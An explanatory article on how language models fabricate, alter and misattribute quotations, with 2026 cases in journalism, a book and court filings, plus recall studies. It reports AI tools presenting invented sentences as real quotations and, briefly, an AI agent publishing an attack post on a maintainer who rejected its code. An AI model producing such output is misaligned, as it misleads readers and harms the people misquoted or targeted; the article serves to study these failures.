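# Why language models attach invented quotations to real people

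## What an invented quotation is and how a language model writes one

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting it, one small piece at a time, from patterns in the enormous body of text its developers trained it on. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. They sometimes put a sentence in quotation marks and credit it to a real person who never said it. The companies that make these chatbots acknowledge the problem. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* lists fabricated quotes, studies and citations among the errors users may meet. Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?* warns that Claude can display quotes that sound convincing but have no basis in fact.

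Both companies call such errors hallucinations. Cossio (2025) points out in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* that the word means something different in medicine, where a patient who hallucinates perceives something that is not there. Some researchers prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for a false memory that a patient reports sincerely, often to fill a gap. That term fits better, though it still describes human memory, and "hallucination" remains the usual word. Cossio also separates intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the text a user has supplied, from extrinsic ones, which conflict with the training data or with reality, and an invented quotation can be either.

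### Four ways for a quotation to be wrong

A writer who quotes someone directly claims that this person is the source, that the person made this remark, and that the wording is exact. A writer who reports the remark indirectly ("the mayor said that repairs would come first") makes only the first two claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) shows how much exact wording matters with the sentence "'Bachelor' has eight letters," which is true but becomes false if "unmarried man" replaces "bachelor," even though the two expressions mean nearly the same thing. News reports often paraphrase most of a statement and quote a few words of it, in which case only the quoted words are claimed to be exact.

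Suppose that Ilse Varden, an imaginary mayor, told her council, "We will repair the bridge before we build another road." Tomas Reck, also imaginary, is her city engineer. Every quotation in the table is made up.

| Kind of error | Made-up example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated quotation | Varden said, "A city that lets its bridges rust has forgotten its own people." | Varden never made such a remark. |
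| Altered quotation | Varden said, "We will repair every bridge before we build another road." | The remark is real, but a word has changed. |
| Misattribution | Reck said, "We will repair the bridge before we build another road." | The words are real, but the speaker is Varden. |
| Paraphrase in quotation marks | Varden said, "Existing infrastructure has to come first." | The idea is Varden's, but the wording is the writer's. |

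Journalists and judges disagree about how exact the wording has to be. An article from the Canadian Journalism Foundation cites the Associated Press stylebook's rule that reporters should never alter a quotation, even to correct its grammar. The article's author, a former wire-service correspondent in Newfoundland, had doubts about making such corrections because a reporter might fix a premier's mistake but leave a fisherman's in print.

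American libel law is looser. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991), Justice Kennedy wrote that readers generally take quotation marks to mean that the words are the speaker's own, verbatim, and that the marks lend authority to the statement and credibility to the author. The Court accepted that reporters always tidy speech to some degree, and held that even a deliberate change counts as a knowing falsehood only if it materially changes the meaning. Anyone who scores a model's quotations also has to decide how much change to allow. Requiring an exact match will fail a quotation over a comma, while checking only the meaning will pass a paraphrase that no newspaper should print inside quotation marks.

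The facts of the case also show how the four kinds overlap. Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst, sued over a profile in which the journalist Janet Malcolm quoted him as calling himself "an intellectual gigolo". That phrase was not on the tapes, but they did record Masson saying that two senior figures in the field saw him as "a private asset but a public liability", which is close in meaning. Malcolm said that some conversations had gone unrecorded and that she had typed up notes of them; Masson denied that she took any notes. The Court left the dispute for a trial. A fabricated quotation has no source in anything the person said or wrote, so a checker can only search for a source and fail to find one. A failed search is strong evidence for a politician whose every speech is online, but much weaker evidence for someone who mostly talks in unrecorded meetings.

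### How a model produces text

A model handles text as tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given all the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned", which could continue with "right", "around" or "back". The software could pick the most likely token every time (greedy decoding), but chatbots usually pick at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers.

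The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If c is the text so far and w₁ to wₙ are the tokens that follow, then

P(w₁ … wₙ | c) = P(w₁ | c) × P(w₂ | c, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | c, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The product of the token probabilities shrinks quickly as a passage gets longer. If each correct token in a 50-token passage has a 90% probability, the model reproduces the whole passage exactly only about once in 200 attempts.

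The probabilities come from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In the first stage, pretraining, the developers feed the model text and adjust the weights so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. A transcript of a speech, a novel full of dialogue and a forum post that misquotes the speech are all text to predict. Training on prediction alone does not separately reward the model for distinguishing genuine quotations from invented ones.

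Later training, or post-training, shapes the resulting base model into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. Some rewards come from human preferences, and others from automatic checks on tasks with a verifiable answer, such as mathematics. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), a paper on invented academic citations, traces hallucination to both stages of training. It argues that next-token prediction favours fluent, plausible text over accurate text, and that training on human feedback can make this worse when raters penalise "I don't know" and reward a confident, well-formed answer. The effect of human feedback depends on what developers choose to reward, and they could reward admissions of ignorance instead.

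A model's parametric memory is what it can reproduce from its weights alone. Its context is the text it has as input while it writes: the user's request, the conversation so far and any documents that the user or a search tool has supplied. A ChatGPT user may not notice which of the two an answer relies on. OpenAI explains that responses rely on what the model learned in training when search is off, and that the model can draw on web pages and cite them when search is on.

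The difference is large for quotations, because a model with the transcript in its context can copy the words. It can still get the attribution wrong. *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, a 2025 study of models answering questions about supplied documents, found few invented facts but a good deal of "attribution drift". In one case, a model restated a senator's opinion at a hearing as a fact about the dangers of TikTok, without mentioning the senator.

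### One quotation, word by word

In this example, someone asks a language model for a short news story about a town that plans to close its library. The example is made up, including the probabilities and the speaker, Maren Oldfield, who plays a well-known campaigner for public libraries. The model has no documents in its context.

1. The model has written "The decision drew criticism from". Since the story is about a library, "residents" might have a probability of 30%, "teachers" 15% and "Maren" 10%. The draw happens to fall on "Maren". "Oldfield" follows almost automatically, because in the training text the two words nearly always stand together.
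2. A few words later the sentence reaches "who said". In a news story an opening quotation mark is now the favourite, at perhaps 60%. Most of the rest goes to "that", which would have led to an indirect report and no quotation at all.
3. The context now holds the topic, the campaigner's name and an open quotation mark. Together they raise the probability of short, quotable sentences in defence of libraries. "Closing" has 20%, "Libraries" 15%, "This" 10%. The draw falls on "Closing".
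4. The rest follows in the same way until the sentence reads "Closing a library costs a town more than it saves." "Community" could have taken the place of "town", and "is" the place of "costs". After "saves", a full stop and a closing mark are nearly certain.

If each of those ten words were a single token with a probability of about 40%, the model would write that exact sentence about once in 9,500 attempts, starting from the opening quotation mark. On another attempt, it would probably attribute a different and equally crisp opinion to Oldfield, but the reader sees only one version.

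At each of these steps, the model takes in the text so far and outputs a list of probabilities for the next token. It does not look up what Oldfield said. The opening quotation mark changes the probabilities, as any token does, but it does not start a separate procedure for reporting speech. The output has the same form whether the words come from a widely printed speech or from general patterns in how campaigners talk. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which can lead them to express doubt or call a search tool. That reasoning is also generated token by token, so only the search brings in an outside record.

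### When the exact words do come out

Some language models have memorised long passages of books, so OpenAI's description of its own models doesn't apply to language models in general. OpenAI calls its models learning machines, not databases, and its help page says they retain no copies of the sentences they train on. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download on 200 books. They gave a model 50 tokens of a book and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if that probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. Most models had memorised little of most books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of *1984* and the first *Harry Potter*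 novel.

In one of their control experiments, the team tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model that had not trained on whole in-copyright books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The test flagged four small parts of the book as memorised. All four were famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and a passage from Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention. Those words very probably appeared many times in Phi 4's training data. Token-by-token prediction can therefore reproduce a real quotation verbatim when the quotation is repeated often enough in training to make the right token by far the most likely at every step.

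When a model reproduces a long quotation exactly, it must have memorised the words or had them in its context, because guessing every word is too unlikely. Llama 3.1 had less than a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of generating any given 50-token passage word for word from a novel published after its training ended, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations. But a model may correctly guess a quotation of five or six words.

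Memorised text also comes out slightly wrong. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a passage from *The Great Gatsby* that an early Llama model reproduced exactly about one time in seven. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, produced a close variant instead. The probability rose to at least 72% when the researchers counted every version they found within five token edits of the original. A model can write an altered quotation this way. The edits were typically to spelling, punctuation and minor points of syntax, so many of them would pass the Supreme Court's test of meaning but fail the stylebook's test.

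These experiments prompt the model with the 50 tokens that come just before the target text, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for a quotation usually supplies only a name and a topic. In the 2025 tests, models reproduced more memorised text when given longer prompts. This suggests that a model may have memorised a remark and still fail to produce it on an ordinary request.

### From speaker to words, and from words to speaker

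A user can ask a model what Varden said about the bridge, or paste in a sentence and ask who said it. In the first case, the model has to produce the whole quotation from little more than a name and a topic, and it can fabricate, alter or paraphrase the words. In the second, the model already has the words and only has to supply a name, so its characteristic error is misattribution. The second task is also easier to guess, because a famous name will sometimes be right by chance. A good score on one task is therefore weak evidence about the other. *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, tests whether models can name the speaker, while most of the harm to people whom models misquote comes from requests for what someone said.

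Researchers have proposed three causes for these errors. The first is a failure of binding, the link a model keeps between a speaker and that speaker's statements. If the link is weak or crossed, the model can attribute words to the wrong person. The second is frequency, since a model recalls less about people and remarks that seldom appear in its training text. The third is genre. News reports have places where a quotation normally goes, and a model that has learned this pattern tends to fill them even when it has no real remark to use.

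There are three main remedies. Retrieval fetches documents and places them in the context, so that the model can copy the words instead of reconstructing them. Abstention means declining to quote or saying that the wording is not known. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* advises developers to give Claude explicit permission to do this. The third group of methods reads or changes the activity inside the network to catch or prevent an invented answer.

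## Published cases and what went wrong in each

In 2026 invented quotations appeared in news articles, a newsletter, a book and many court filings. The people responsible, or their employers, explained how it happened in four of these cases, and a judge set out the facts of a fifth in an order. The table summarizes the cases, largely as those responsible described them.

| Case | Tool | What the user wanted from it | Who raised the alarm |
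|---|---|---|---|
| Brief in *Leiske v. Kidd*, 22 January | Perplexity Enterprise | Help drafting and condensing arguments | The opposing lawyers |
| Ars Technica article, 13 February | ChatGPT, after a Claude-based tool refused | Verbatim passages from a blog post | The blogger |
| Peter Vandermeersch's newsletter, from October 2025 | ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's notebook tool | Summaries of reports | A reporter for the newspaper NRC |
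| New York Times article, 14 April | Not disclosed | A politician's latest public remarks | A reader |
| *The Future of Truth*, a book published in May | ChatGPT and Claude | Help with research, writing and editing | A New York Times reporter |

The explanations came from people with jobs or reputations to protect, so they can be false and need to be checked against the false quotations themselves. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes an assistant U.S. attorney who told a court that fabricated quotations came from a draft filed by mistake, and did not mention the AI platform that had produced them. The Justice Department's misconduct office found that the attorney had knowingly violated the duty of candor.

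### A blog post the tool may not have opened

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February he turned down a code change from an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to act online with little supervision. A post attacking Shambaugh appeared on the agent's website, and he blogged about it. On 13 February the technology site Ars Technica covered the story, with quotations it credited to his blog. Shambaugh replied in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he had written none of them and that Ars Technica had never contacted him. In one of the quotations, which 404 Media reprinted in *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, he supposedly warned that "the boundary between human intent and machine output" would become harder to trace.

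Ars Technica pulled the story the same day. The site confirmed in its *Editor's Note* (2026), published that Sunday, that an AI tool had generated the quotations. Harrison Dupré later reported in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* that the site had dismissed the reporter responsible.

Shambaugh guessed that the reporters had asked ChatGPT or something similar for quotations and that it had failed to open the page. His blog blocks AI agents, and he had tried unsuccessfully to turn off the block the previous day. The post was also only days old, so it was very unlikely to be in the training data. With no text to copy or recall, a model would have had to make up Shambaugh's sentences, as in the library example.

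The reporter, Benj Edwards, gave a different account in a statement reproduced in Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI*. He said he was in bed with a fever, adding material from Shambaugh's post to a draft. He tried an experimental tool, built on Anthropic's Claude Code, that was meant to extract verbatim passages. The tool refused to process the post, which described harassment, so he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. He "inadvertently ended up with a paraphrased version" of Shambaugh's words and did not check it against the blog.

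If that is right, the block on the blog made no difference, because ChatGPT had the post in its context. But Edwards does not explain how a paraphrase ended up in quotation marks. ChatGPT may have presented its own sentences as extracts, or Edwards may have mistaken its paraphrase for the extracts he had wanted from the first tool. Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes* also asks why he needed an AI tool for a fairly short post.

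Edwards's version deserves more weight because he was there and Shambaugh was guessing. It is also unflattering to Edwards, since a reporter who had the text to paste could have checked the quotations against it. The two false sentences that Shambaugh and 404 Media reprinted don't settle the question. They are general remarks about AI agents, with no detail from the incident, and a model could have written them with or without the post.

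A language model can invent quotations even when it has the source text. In *When AI becomes the deceiver in the room*, Lasica reports a complaint from Steven Rosenbaum, who wrote *The Future of Truth*. Rosenbaum says that when he gives ChatGPT a transcript and asks for five good quotes, it too often returns some that are not in the transcript. This is one user's impression, but Edwards describes the same failure.

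### Summaries printed as speech

On 14 April The New York Times reported that the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, had secured a majority. The article quoted Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, on members of his party who had joined Carney's Liberals. He had supposedly said in March that if "these turncoats have any shred of integrity left," they should resign that night and run in a by-election the next day. Cyca (2026), in *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*, found that a reader named Iris had looked through Poilievre's March speeches for the remark and questioned it on the social network Bluesky a day after publication. The Times corrected the article on 1 May. A spokesperson blamed the delay on the reporter not using Bluesky regularly.

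The correction, which Willison (2026) quotes, called the remark an AI-generated "summary of his views about Canadian politics" that the AI had rendered as a quotation. The spokesperson told Cyca that the reporter had used an AI tool, which the paper would not name, to find Poilievre's most recent public remarks. The tool returned links to a video of a speech, along with purported quotations from it. By this account, the tool added the quotation marks, and the link next to them made the words look well sourced.

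The tool's summary misrepresented what Poilievre said. In the April speech that the Times quoted in its correction, he said that constituents should be able to petition to "throw them out" if their member switches parties. In the invented remark, he instead calls for immediate resignation and adds an insult that, as the Times conceded, he did not use in that speech. Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* notes that the original article also gave the wrong month for the speech.

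It is unclear from the Times's account whether the tool ever had the words of the speech, since a link to a video does not provide a transcript. The model may have worked from news coverage of Poilievre, or from general patterns in how opposition leaders talk about defectors. Shambaugh suspected that a tool at Ars Technica wrote quotations for a source it had not read, and the same may have happened at the Times.

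Peter Vandermeersch's newsletter had many more false quotations. Vandermeersch had edited the Dutch newspaper NRC and run the Irish arm of its owner, Mediahuis, before becoming the group's fellow in journalism and society. His newsletter was largely about maintaining journalistic standards in the age of AI. Menno van den Bos, reporting for NRC, could not find some of its quotations in the articles and studies Vandermeersch cited. Seven of the people quoted confirmed that they had never made the statements (Desmarais, *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes*, 2026). In all, 15 of 53 posts contained quotations that were AI-generated "or otherwise fabricated" (CJR, *Did I Really Say That?*, 2026). Two Irish newspapers that had reprinted some of the posts took them down.

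Vandermeersch (2026), in *I am admitting my mistake*, gives two different explanations for his false quotations. He had summarised reports with AI tools, trusted the summaries and put words into people's mouths "when I should have presented them as paraphrases". Some of the words reflected his own interpretation, which suggests that he added the quotation marks himself. But he also says he fell into "the trap of hallucinations" and describes the "irresistible quotes" that language models produce, which suggests that the tools generated the quotations. He admits that he had known for months that some quotations were wrong and had not corrected them.

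The Irish Times' *Peter Vandermeersch controversy illustrates AI challenge more vividly than anything he wrote* (2026) considers two possible explanations. Either the tools made up whole quotations and Vandermeersch failed to verify them, or he turned indirect speech into direct speech, which broke a second rule. He declined to comment further. The article reprints one of the false remarks, attributed to Emily Bell, a professor at Columbia University: "the next frontier of journalism is not immersive technology, but immersive understanding". When NRC asked whether Bell had said this, the reply was "I certainly hope not, because it makes me sound like an idiot".

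Each explanation could be true of different quotations. The CJR article is a response from the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia, by one of the people misquoted. Its author objects that Vandermeersch cannot have paraphrased words that did not exist. Vandermeersch had credited eight people with remarks in *Journalism 2050*, a special issue on the future of the profession. According to CJR, none of the eight appeared in the issue (though the article's author cohosts a podcast of the same name), and van den Bos could not find the remarks anywhere else.

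The objection is convincing for those eight quotations. There seems to have been no original remark to paraphrase, so they count as fabricated. The objection is weaker for the other posts, where Vandermeersch may have put quotation marks around an accurate summary of a real report.

### Quotations that changed in editing

Five days after Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth: How AI Reshapes Reality* came out, a New York Times reporter called to ask about a quotation attributed to an unnamed researcher at DARPA, the U.S. military's research agency. The New York Times' *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up* identified more than half a dozen false or misattributed quotations in the sections the newspaper had reviewed. Rosenbaum admitted to "a handful". By October, Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth*, put the number at 26 quotations that failed a check. Harbinger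 (2026), in *Steven Rosenbaum*, the notes to a November podcast interview, reports that about 20 AI-fabricated quotations got past some 30 people who worked on the book. The counts may differ because Rosenbaum's could include genuine quotations attributed to the wrong source.

Rosenbaum attributes some of the damage to editing. The manuscript went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, and he writes that the AI "fixed" quotations along the way. A model could easily do this, because when someone asks it to smooth a paragraph, it writes the whole paragraph out again and can change the quoted words just as it can change the rest.

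The explanation fits some of the quotations much better than others. The Times asked four of the people quoted:

- Lee McIntyre, who studies the philosophy of science at Boston University, confirmed the first part of a quotation but not the second, and thought the phrase "societal value" looked odd. A tool that was polishing a real quotation could have extended it in this way.
- Kara Swisher, a technology journalist, "never said that". Rosenbaum writes that the new edition quotes Swisher correctly and that he confirmed the wording with her. A real remark may therefore exist, but it is not clear that the false one grew out of it.
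- Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist, could not have written the two passages that Rosenbaum credited to *How Emotions Are Made*. They aren't in the book, and Barrett rejects what they claim. It is hard to see how light editing of her prose could have produced them.
- Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, did say the words in question, but in a 2023 radio interview and not in the book that Rosenbaum cited. The speaker and the wording are right and only the source is wrong, so a change of wording cannot be the explanation.

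Editing is a good explanation for McIntyre's quotation and perhaps for Swisher's. An early draft with the correct wording would prove this, and a manuscript with 4,000 tracked changes should contain one.

In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a fee dispute in Delaware's Court of Chancery, the plaintiffs' lawyer used an AI tool to revise a brief. According to the judge's order, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), opposing lawyers pointed out fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and false statements of law in the brief. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the false statements.

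One of those statements was that fiduciaries, people who manage something on behalf of others, almost always have a financial stake in line with the interests they serve. The brief cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a real 2002 decision about the use of corporate funds for personal benefit, which does not contain that idea. The lawyer protested that the cited authorities "are real". That was true of *Perconti* but did not help, because even without the quotation marks, the brief attributed to the court a point it had not made.

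Brinsa adds that the tool was Perplexity Enterprise and that the lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee. A junior attorney and a paralegal had checked the citations, but the lawyer filed the brief without verifying them personally, and the court later ordered a $2,500 payment. Perplexity is a search tool, but a model can summarize a legal argument without opening any of the decisions it cites.

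### Words with no document behind them

Barrett's two passages seem to come from parametric memory. Her best-known theory is that the brain constructs emotions, and one of the false passages keeps the verb "construct" but changes its object, describing emotions as "how we construct truth". A model that had learned what Barrett writes about, but not the sentences of the book, might produce something like this. This is an inference, since nobody has published the prompt.

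In an older court case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers relied on ChatGPT for legal research and cited and quoted from at least six decisions that do not exist. Charlotin records in *AI Hallucination Cases* that when the other side and the court challenged the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Since the opinions did not exist, no search could have put them in the model's context.

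Several of the false quotations from 2026 also share a "not X but Y" contrast. In them, Barrett says that emotions "aren't just reactions to truth" but a way of constructing it, Swisher says that a language model is bound not by any ethical framework but by its training data, McIntyre says that falsehoods are there "not to misinform, but to displace truth", and Bell says that the next frontier is not technology but understanding. These four people have different lines of work, and the contrast is common in chatbot prose, so the wording most likely came from general patterns the models had learned for quotable sentences, as the genre explanation would predict. The evidence is thin, because reporters chose which quotations to reprint, plenty of people write this way, and the false remarks attributed to Shambaugh and Poilievre do not follow the pattern.

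### Counting the cases

Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-hallucinated material. It contained 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it had grown by half to 2,184, of which 1,492 came from the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal data company. The increase could reflect more use of AI, more checking by judges and opposing lawyers, or more thorough collecting of cases.

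These totals cover all kinds of hallucinated material. Pfefferkorn explains that Charlotin distinguishes invented cases from false quotations of real ones. Social Science Space reports that invented citations were the most common type up to December 2025, and that false quotations were also frequent. Tobitt (2026) keeps a list of the main known incidents in journalism, *AI journalism mistakes*, for the trade publication Press Gazette.

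Neither list can give an error rate, because nobody knows how many briefs and articles people wrote with AI and got right. Vandermeersch's 15 posts out of 53 is the closest to a rate in the four publishing cases, but it describes one man's working habits over a few months. To measure how often a tool misquotes, researchers have to give it a fixed set of questions and check every answer.

The cases are also weak evidence about causes inside the model, because binding, frequency and genre could each account for the same false sentence. An investigator would need at least the model version, the prompt and the full output to begin to separate these causes. The Times will not even name its tool. Vaquill counted 587 American entries involving lawyers in Charlotin's database, and in 466 of them the tool is listed as "Implied" or "Unidentified".

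The errors that come to light are probably not typical. Bell and Swisher thought their false quotations made them sound ridiculous, and Barrett's contradicted her own science. McIntyre, by contrast, found the ideas in the flagged quotations "concordant with my work" and objected only to the wording. People have much less reason to complain when a remark invented for them is sensible and in character, and they may not notice that it is invented.

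## Recall tests: how fame and frequency affect attribution

A recall test asks a model a fixed set of questions without giving it documents or a search tool, so it must answer from its parametric memory. Researchers first ran such tests on general knowledge. *Dreaming Up Authors* (Zhong, Yirga and colleagues, 2026) recounts two results from 2023. Kandpal and colleagues found that models answer factual questions more accurately when more of their training documents are relevant to the question. Mallen and colleagues, who built the PopQA question set, found that models struggle with subjects whose Wikipedia pages get few views. Later tests ask who said or wrote something, which is closer to the problem of false quotations.

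### Naming the speaker

Researchers at New York University introduced AttriBench, which consists of two sets of quotations, in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*. They started from a collection of about 500,000 quotations, kept those of 5 to 30 words and removed any listed under more than one author. They then matched authors from different groups by fame, measured by the number of Google results for each name. One set has 7,964 quotations by 2,968 authors, divided equally among Black men, Black women, White men and White women. The other has 7,656 quotations by 3,324 Asian, Black, Latino and White authors. A typical name in either set returns about 100,000 results.

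The researchers tested 11 models on each quotation, using two separate prompts. In the direct prompt, they asked who the author was. In the indirect prompt, they asked for a brief summary of the quotation's context, which the model could give with or without naming the author.

GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet did best on the direct prompt. They named the right author for 25 to 27% of the quotations in the first set and 21 to 23% in the second. At least six of the other models scored under 10% on both sets.

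The table shows how two of the models answered in the first set. The wrong-name figures are 100% minus the paper's rates for right names and for no name.

| Model and prompt | Right name | Wrong name | No name | Share of names that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, direct | 26.7% | 60.3% | 13.0% | 31% |
| GPT-5.1, indirect | 13.0% | 29.2% | 57.8% | 31% |
| Kimi-K2.5, direct | 22.5% | 66.5% | 11.0% | 25% |
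| Kimi-K2.5, indirect | 16.4% | 49.2% | 34.4% | 25% |

When asked for an author, GPT-5.1 usually gave a name, and that name was wrong about seven times in ten. On the indirect prompt, both models left out far more names, but the names they gave were no more reliable (last column). If they had mainly left out their lowest-confidence names, the share of correct names among those given should have gone up. The scoring may hide some improvement, because it counts any other person mentioned in a summary as a wrong author.

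Accuracy rose steadily with the author's fame in all 11 models, and the link was strongest in the most accurate ones. This may be partly because a model that gets 2% right overall has little room to do worse on obscure authors.

Fame does not fully explain the differences in accuracy. GPT-5.1 and Claude were about 10 percentage points more accurate for White men than for any other group in the first set, although the groups were equally famous. In the second set, nine of the 11 models were at least twice as accurate for White authors as for Latino or Asian authors. The researchers used Google to check whether White men's names appear next to their quotations more often online. For a sample of 3,188 quotations, it returned similar numbers of pages containing both the name and the words for all four groups.

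Lucky guesses may explain some of the 10-point gap, but they are unlikely to explain all of it because there are thousands of possible authors. In the original collection, 82% of the authors are White and 64% are male. If a model's guesses follow a similar pattern, more of its lucky guesses will name White men.

The researchers also ran the test with the answer in the prompt, which listed five quotations with their authors, including the one being tested. Accuracy on the direct prompt was then nearly perfect, so the low scores without the answer reflect poor recall rather than a failure to understand the task. The indirect prompt still caused some failures. In the first set, GPT-5.1 left out or got wrong at most 4.6% of the authors in any group, while Llama-4 Maverick failed for 15% of White men and 26% of Black women.

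AttriBench tests only whether models can name the speaker, which limits its use as a measure of false quotation. The researchers also switched off reasoning in every model that allowed it and used the lowest setting in the one that did not. With reasoning on, a model might recall more names or withhold more of its guesses. The authors in the two sets are also not the ones users ask about most, so 27% is not an estimate of accuracy in everyday use.

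Some quotations in the source collection may be misattributed, and a model that names the real speaker of one would be marked wrong. The researchers checked 200 quotations by hand and found two with the wrong author. Even if the true error rate is three or four times higher, it can explain only a small part of the low scores. Removing quotations attributed to more than one person probably helped, but it would not catch a false attribution that everyone repeats.

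### Naming the authors of a paper

Zhong and colleagues asked language models who wrote academic papers, which have public citation counts. They sampled 9,108 papers from eight fields at 13 citation levels, from 0–2 to more than 4,096. They gave each paper's title and year to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and asked for a list of authors.

The error rate is the number of false and missing names divided by the number of different names across the real author list and the model's list. Suppose a paper has five authors, and the model names three of them, leaves out two and adds two false names. The lists contain seven different names, four of which are errors, so the error rate is 57%.

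For papers with at most two citations, the average error rate was above 98% in all three models. For papers with more than 4,096 citations, it was about 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude. Error rates fell as citations rose in every field. In a regression that controlled for field, year, title length and number of authors, the odds of an error fell by about 35% with each doubling of citations.

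The prompt required the models to give names, so the rates may overstate how often a chatbot would give false authors when it could decline. The models also named too many authors for papers that had few. For single-author papers, they gave 2.5 names on average, and 2.3 of those were false.

GPT-4o could often recognise author lists that it could not produce. Zhong and colleagues gave it the same papers as a multiple-choice test, with the true list of authors and three false lists of the same length, drawn from other authors in the field. They adjusted the scores so that 0% meant chance level and 100% meant every answer was right. For papers with at most two citations, GPT-4o scored 79%, against less than 1% when it had to write the names itself. They conclude that the model fails mostly because it can't recall what it has learned, not because it lacks the knowledge completely.

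The first version of the test was too easy to settle this, because a model could pick the true list just by associating one of the authors with the topic. In a harder version, the false lists kept the first author and replaced one co-author with someone who had worked with the first author on another paper. The score fell to 53%, still far above chance. Even in this version, a model may be able to choose the true list without knowing the paper. If each false list replaces a different co-author, the names on the true list recur most often among the four options.

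If the same gap exists for quotations, a model might pick a person's real remark out of four options and still write a false one when asked for the real one. Choosing among four options takes much less information than reproducing 20 words in order, so a good multiple-choice score would not show that the model had stored the exact wording.

### How much repetition exact recall takes

In *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, Niimi (2025) looked for the number of citations at which a model starts to reproduce a paper's reference exactly. Niimi asked GPT-4.1 to suggest five papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked all 100 references by hand. The model reproduced references almost verbatim for papers with more than roughly 1,000 citations. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi's longer analysis of the same 100 references, estimates that the shift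 from invention to recall begins at around 90 citations and that near-perfect recall begins at 1,248.

The least-cited paper in the near-perfect group had 1,248 citations. Many references to papers above that level still contained errors, including those to papers with 3,143, 12,218 and 19,612 citations. Only 15 of the 100 references were correct in every detail, although the median paper had 818 citations. Niimi measured accuracy with a similarity score that compares meaning more than exact wording, so a reference can score above 0.9 out of 1 with the wrong year and page numbers. The data show that repetition helps a great deal, but they are too few and too noisy to set a reliable threshold. They also come from only one model and one field.

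As citations increased, the accuracy of titles and first authors improved first. Co-authors and journal names began to improve only at around 1,000 citations, and the accuracy of the year was unrelated to citations. A model may learn quotations in a similar order, picking up who spoke and what the remark was about long before the exact wording or the occasion. If so, it would put paraphrases in quotation marks and attribute them to the right speaker.

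In the error with 19,612 citations, GPT-4.1 listed the names from a famous paper on generative adversarial networks, a technique for producing images and other data, but added "A Review and New Perspectives" to the title. Neither of the two well-known papers that these researchers wrote on the subject has those words in its title. Survey articles with similar titles exist, and the model seems to have blended them. High frequency did not prevent the error, because several similar references were also frequent.

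### When a common association displaces a rarer one

Researchers call it knowledge overshadowing when something that appears often in a model's training data displaces something that appears less often. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) describes the two as sharing a background, such as a topic. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes detecting it by deleting the rarer detail from the question. If the model's probabilities hardly change, the detail had little effect on the answer.

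In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked a model for a famous singer in North Korea, and it named Kim Jong Un. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote the paper "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures", and its answer included Kaplan, who wrote a different and much better-known paper on scaling laws.

To measure the effect, they trained models on artificial sentences whose frequencies they could control. Some of the sentences combined a shared phrase with detail a, and led to answer A. Others combined the same phrase with detail b, and led to answer B. Overshadowing occurs when the model sees the phrase with detail b and still gives answer A. Zhang and colleagues divided the rate of this error by the rate at which the model correctly gave A for detail a, and called the result R. If the training data contains P times as many sentences of the first kind as of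 the second, then

R = α log(P / P₀)

where α and P₀ are constants fitted to the results. Going from 2:1 to 10:1 therefore raises R by as much as going from 10:1 to 50:1. R also rose when the shared phrase was longer compared with the distinguishing detail, and when the model was larger.

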